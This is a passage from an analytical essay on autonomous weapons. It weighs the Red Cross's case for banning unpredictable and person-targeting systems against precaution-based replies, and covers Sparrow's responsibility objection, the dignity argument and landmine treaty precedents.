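Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted it. The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than either reaction suggests, because any state could also have vetoed a finished protocol. The majority lost a clear commitment and probably some time, but it never had a way to make Russia or the United States accept a treaty.

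### From residual risk to a ban

One common argument for a treaty is that states should ban fully autonomous weapons because none can be free of risk. The same reasoning would ban artillery, so the argument needs another premise. The Red Cross has offered one since 2021 by calling for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

"Sufficiently" allows for some risk. A munition known to hit the wrong thing once in 100 shots over open desert might pass this test there, while one that has never failed might not pass for use in a town if nobody has tried it in one. The law requires whoever orders an attack to judge whether it will distinguish soldiers from civilians and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Nobody can judge this without a fair idea of what the weapon will hit. Soldiers are hard to predict too, but the person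 who launches a weapon has to foresee what it will do because, unlike a soldier, it has no legal duties of its own.

The Red Cross's argument is much better than one that demands zero risk, and it fits what testers know about distribution shift. But the Red Cross gives no measure of how much understanding is enough, and each army would probably decide whether its own weapons met the standard.

The Red Cross says the July draft's rule on unpredictable effects reflects the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, so by itself the rule would add little. It therefore also wants rules that forbid autonomous weapons that target people and limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Such objects stay military, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. Like the limits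 on area and time that commanders can set for drones, these rules would reduce the chance of a wrong attack even if the software got no better.

Opponents of a ban reply that the law requires attackers to take precautions but does not require them to avoid every mistake. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military. (The United States has not joined that protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.) An officer who does so and still kills civilians by mistake has not broken this rule. *Out of the loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) describes the law of armed conflict as a balance between military necessity and humanity, and examines whether autonomous weapons comply with the rules that states wrote to achieve that balance. On this view, such a weapon may be lawful against ships at sea and unlawful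 in a city, and a ban on the whole class would forbid both uses. Human soldiers and sailors also make terrible mistakes, as the Vincennes crew did, but people do not conclude from this that navies should have no crews.

The reply rebuts the demand for zero risk, but it doesn't show that any particular weapon is lawful. The 1977 protocol also requires attackers to choose weapons and methods with the aim of minimising harm to civilians. An army may therefore have to use a piloted drone if one is available and safer for civilians, though the law may favour an autonomous drone if that is safer. Someone has to compare the two, which the Pentagon's review checklists don't require.

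Supporters of a ban can still argue that commanders will judge badly under pressure, and that a simple rule is harder to interpret loosely than a duty to do what is feasible. The Red Cross adds that armed groups could acquire weapons designed to hunt people, and that police forces could use them too. Better accuracy would not remove that danger and might increase it. A ban might also rule out some weapons that would have saved civilians, so its supporters need to show that misuse is the greater danger.

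### Who answers for what the machine does

The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* groups the objections to these weapons into those about risk, law and morality. Some of the moral objections would remain even if the weapons became very reliable.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. If an autonomous weapon killed people in a way nobody could have foreseen, it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who did not choose the target and may have warned that the system would sometimes choose badly. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who could not control the choice, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Because nobody could fairly take the blame, Sparrow concluded that armies should not use the weapon.

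In a doctoral thesis on the law, Hughes (2020) argues that an autonomous weapon acts as both a weapon and a fighter, but that the rules for each assume humans will apply them and answer for violations.

The usual reply is that responsibility stays with people. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) proposes seven principles meant to preserve human judgment and responsibility over the use of force. Even opponents of the weapons accept part of this reply. In *Box V* (2026), the campaign Stop Killer Robots welcomes the March draft's statement that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines.

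A commander can foresee the risk of an attack on civilians without knowing which mission will go wrong. If a drone has a 1 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle on each mission, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one such attack over 100 independent missions. The commander can know that before the first launch, so it is fair to hold him responsible for accepting the risk. Sparrow's argument is much stronger when nobody could have known the risk, for example because the weapon met conditions unlike any in its tests. The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would remove many of those cases.

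Naming a responsible officer doesn't fully solve the problem. If the officer could not have known about a flaw, punishing him is unfair, but then there is nobody to punish. Armies already have this problem without AI. Nobody was punished for the Patriot shootdowns, for example. A state can also take responsibility when no individual is guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed by the Vincennes, without admitting legal liability. Compensation gives the families something and governments a reason to be careful, but it won't satisfy people who think a particular person must answer for a killing.

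### Should a machine decide to kill?

According to the dignity argument, a machine should not decide to kill a person, however well it chooses. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines are neither moral nor mortal, so they should not have power over life and death. A machine can't understand what it takes from someone by killing him. The software treats him as a pattern that matches a target, and nobody has considered whether he in particular should die. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also appeals to more than legal compliance. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), on a 2016 meeting of experts, says limits on autonomy should respect "the principles of humanity" and the public conscience.

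One reply is that modern war seldom offers this kind of respect. An artillery crew firing at a trench six miles away knows nothing about the people in it. Officers using Lavender in Gaza reportedly checked little more than that the target was a man. If dignity requires someone to consider the victim as a person, many killings by humans violate it too. Supporters of the argument can accept this and say that those killings are also wrong, or that existing bad practices don't justify adopting a worse one.

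Another reply is that the machine decides nothing, because a person decided to launch it. This is convincing for a missile sent at one ship, but much less so for the ten Ukrainian drones reportedly programmed to destroy everything they encountered, because the person who launched them did not know who would be there.

The hardest objection to answer is that requiring human decisions could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose that soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians in an operation and machines would wrongly kill four. Requiring human decisions would then mean six more deaths. Some people would accept this, just as many would refuse to let software sentence people to death even if it convicted fewer innocent people than juries do. Others think that saving those six people matters more than having a human decide.

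A strict version of the dignity argument, that a machine should never decide to kill, would also prohibit more than most governments want to. The Red Cross would allow autonomous attacks on tanks and warships, which have people inside them. Its position makes sense as a way to protect civilians and surrendering soldiers, but it doesn't follow from that principle.

Both moral objections apply even to a weapon that never makes a mistake. A drone that always recognises civilians, medics and people who are surrendering might search a valley for a day and kill 40 enemy soldiers, all of them lawful targets. Someone who holds the dignity view would object to every death, because no person chose any of the 40. The responsibility objection is weaker here, because there is no wrongful killing to answer for. But the drone may have destroyed a lawful target that its commander would have spared, perhaps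 to protect ceasefire talks that the attack then ended, and he might truthfully say that he never decided to attack it.

A weapon also cannot be free of error in every sense. An engineer can check whether a drone mistook a bus for a tank. But the law also requires a judgment about whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and there is often no agreed answer to check that judgment against. Two reasonable officers may disagree about whether destroying a bridge would justify three civilian deaths. If a machine makes that choice, someone can object that a machine should not have made it, even if they cannot show that the choice was wrong.

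### Landmines and other weapons that act alone

Armies have used weapons that kill with no operator present for well over a century, and the law has never required them to be free of risk. A landmine, a very simple example, targets whoever steps on it, whether soldier or child.

The earliest treaty rules limited how long a weapon could stay dangerous. A 1907 Hague convention required a floating contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lost control of it. Torpedoes had to become harmless if they missed.

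In 1996 CCW members went further and wrote failure rates into a revised protocol on mines. When an army scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, at least 90 per cent must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The protocol therefore allows up to ten of every 10,000 mines to remain deadly after four months. Armies that lay longer-lasting anti-personnel mines by hand must generally fence, mark and watch the area. The United States, Russia and China have all joined this protocol, so the major powers have accepted binding limits, including numerical ones, on weapons that act alone.

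Campaigners thought these limits far too weak. Supporters of a complete ban left the CCW and wrote the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty in about a year. It forbids mines that explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and the Red Cross uses almost the same words in its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The treaty still allows mines that a soldier sets off by hand and mines designed for vehicles. It therefore distinguishes weapons by who triggers them and whether they are meant for people, much as the Red Cross now proposes for autonomous weapons.

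The comparison between mines and drones is imperfect. Mines cause their worst harm because they can't distinguish between people and may lie in a field for decades. A drone may recognise some targets, and it runs out of power within hours. But a mine stays where it is, so soldiers can map it and fence it off, while a drone that searches for targets can mistakenly attack people in the next village.

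States could write a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW in the same way, and Løvold thinks those that want binding rules will now have to. The Mine Ban Treaty gives them some encouragement, since about 160 states belong to it and it has made mines disreputable even in some countries that never joined. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving because their governments considered a Russian invasion a greater danger than the mines.
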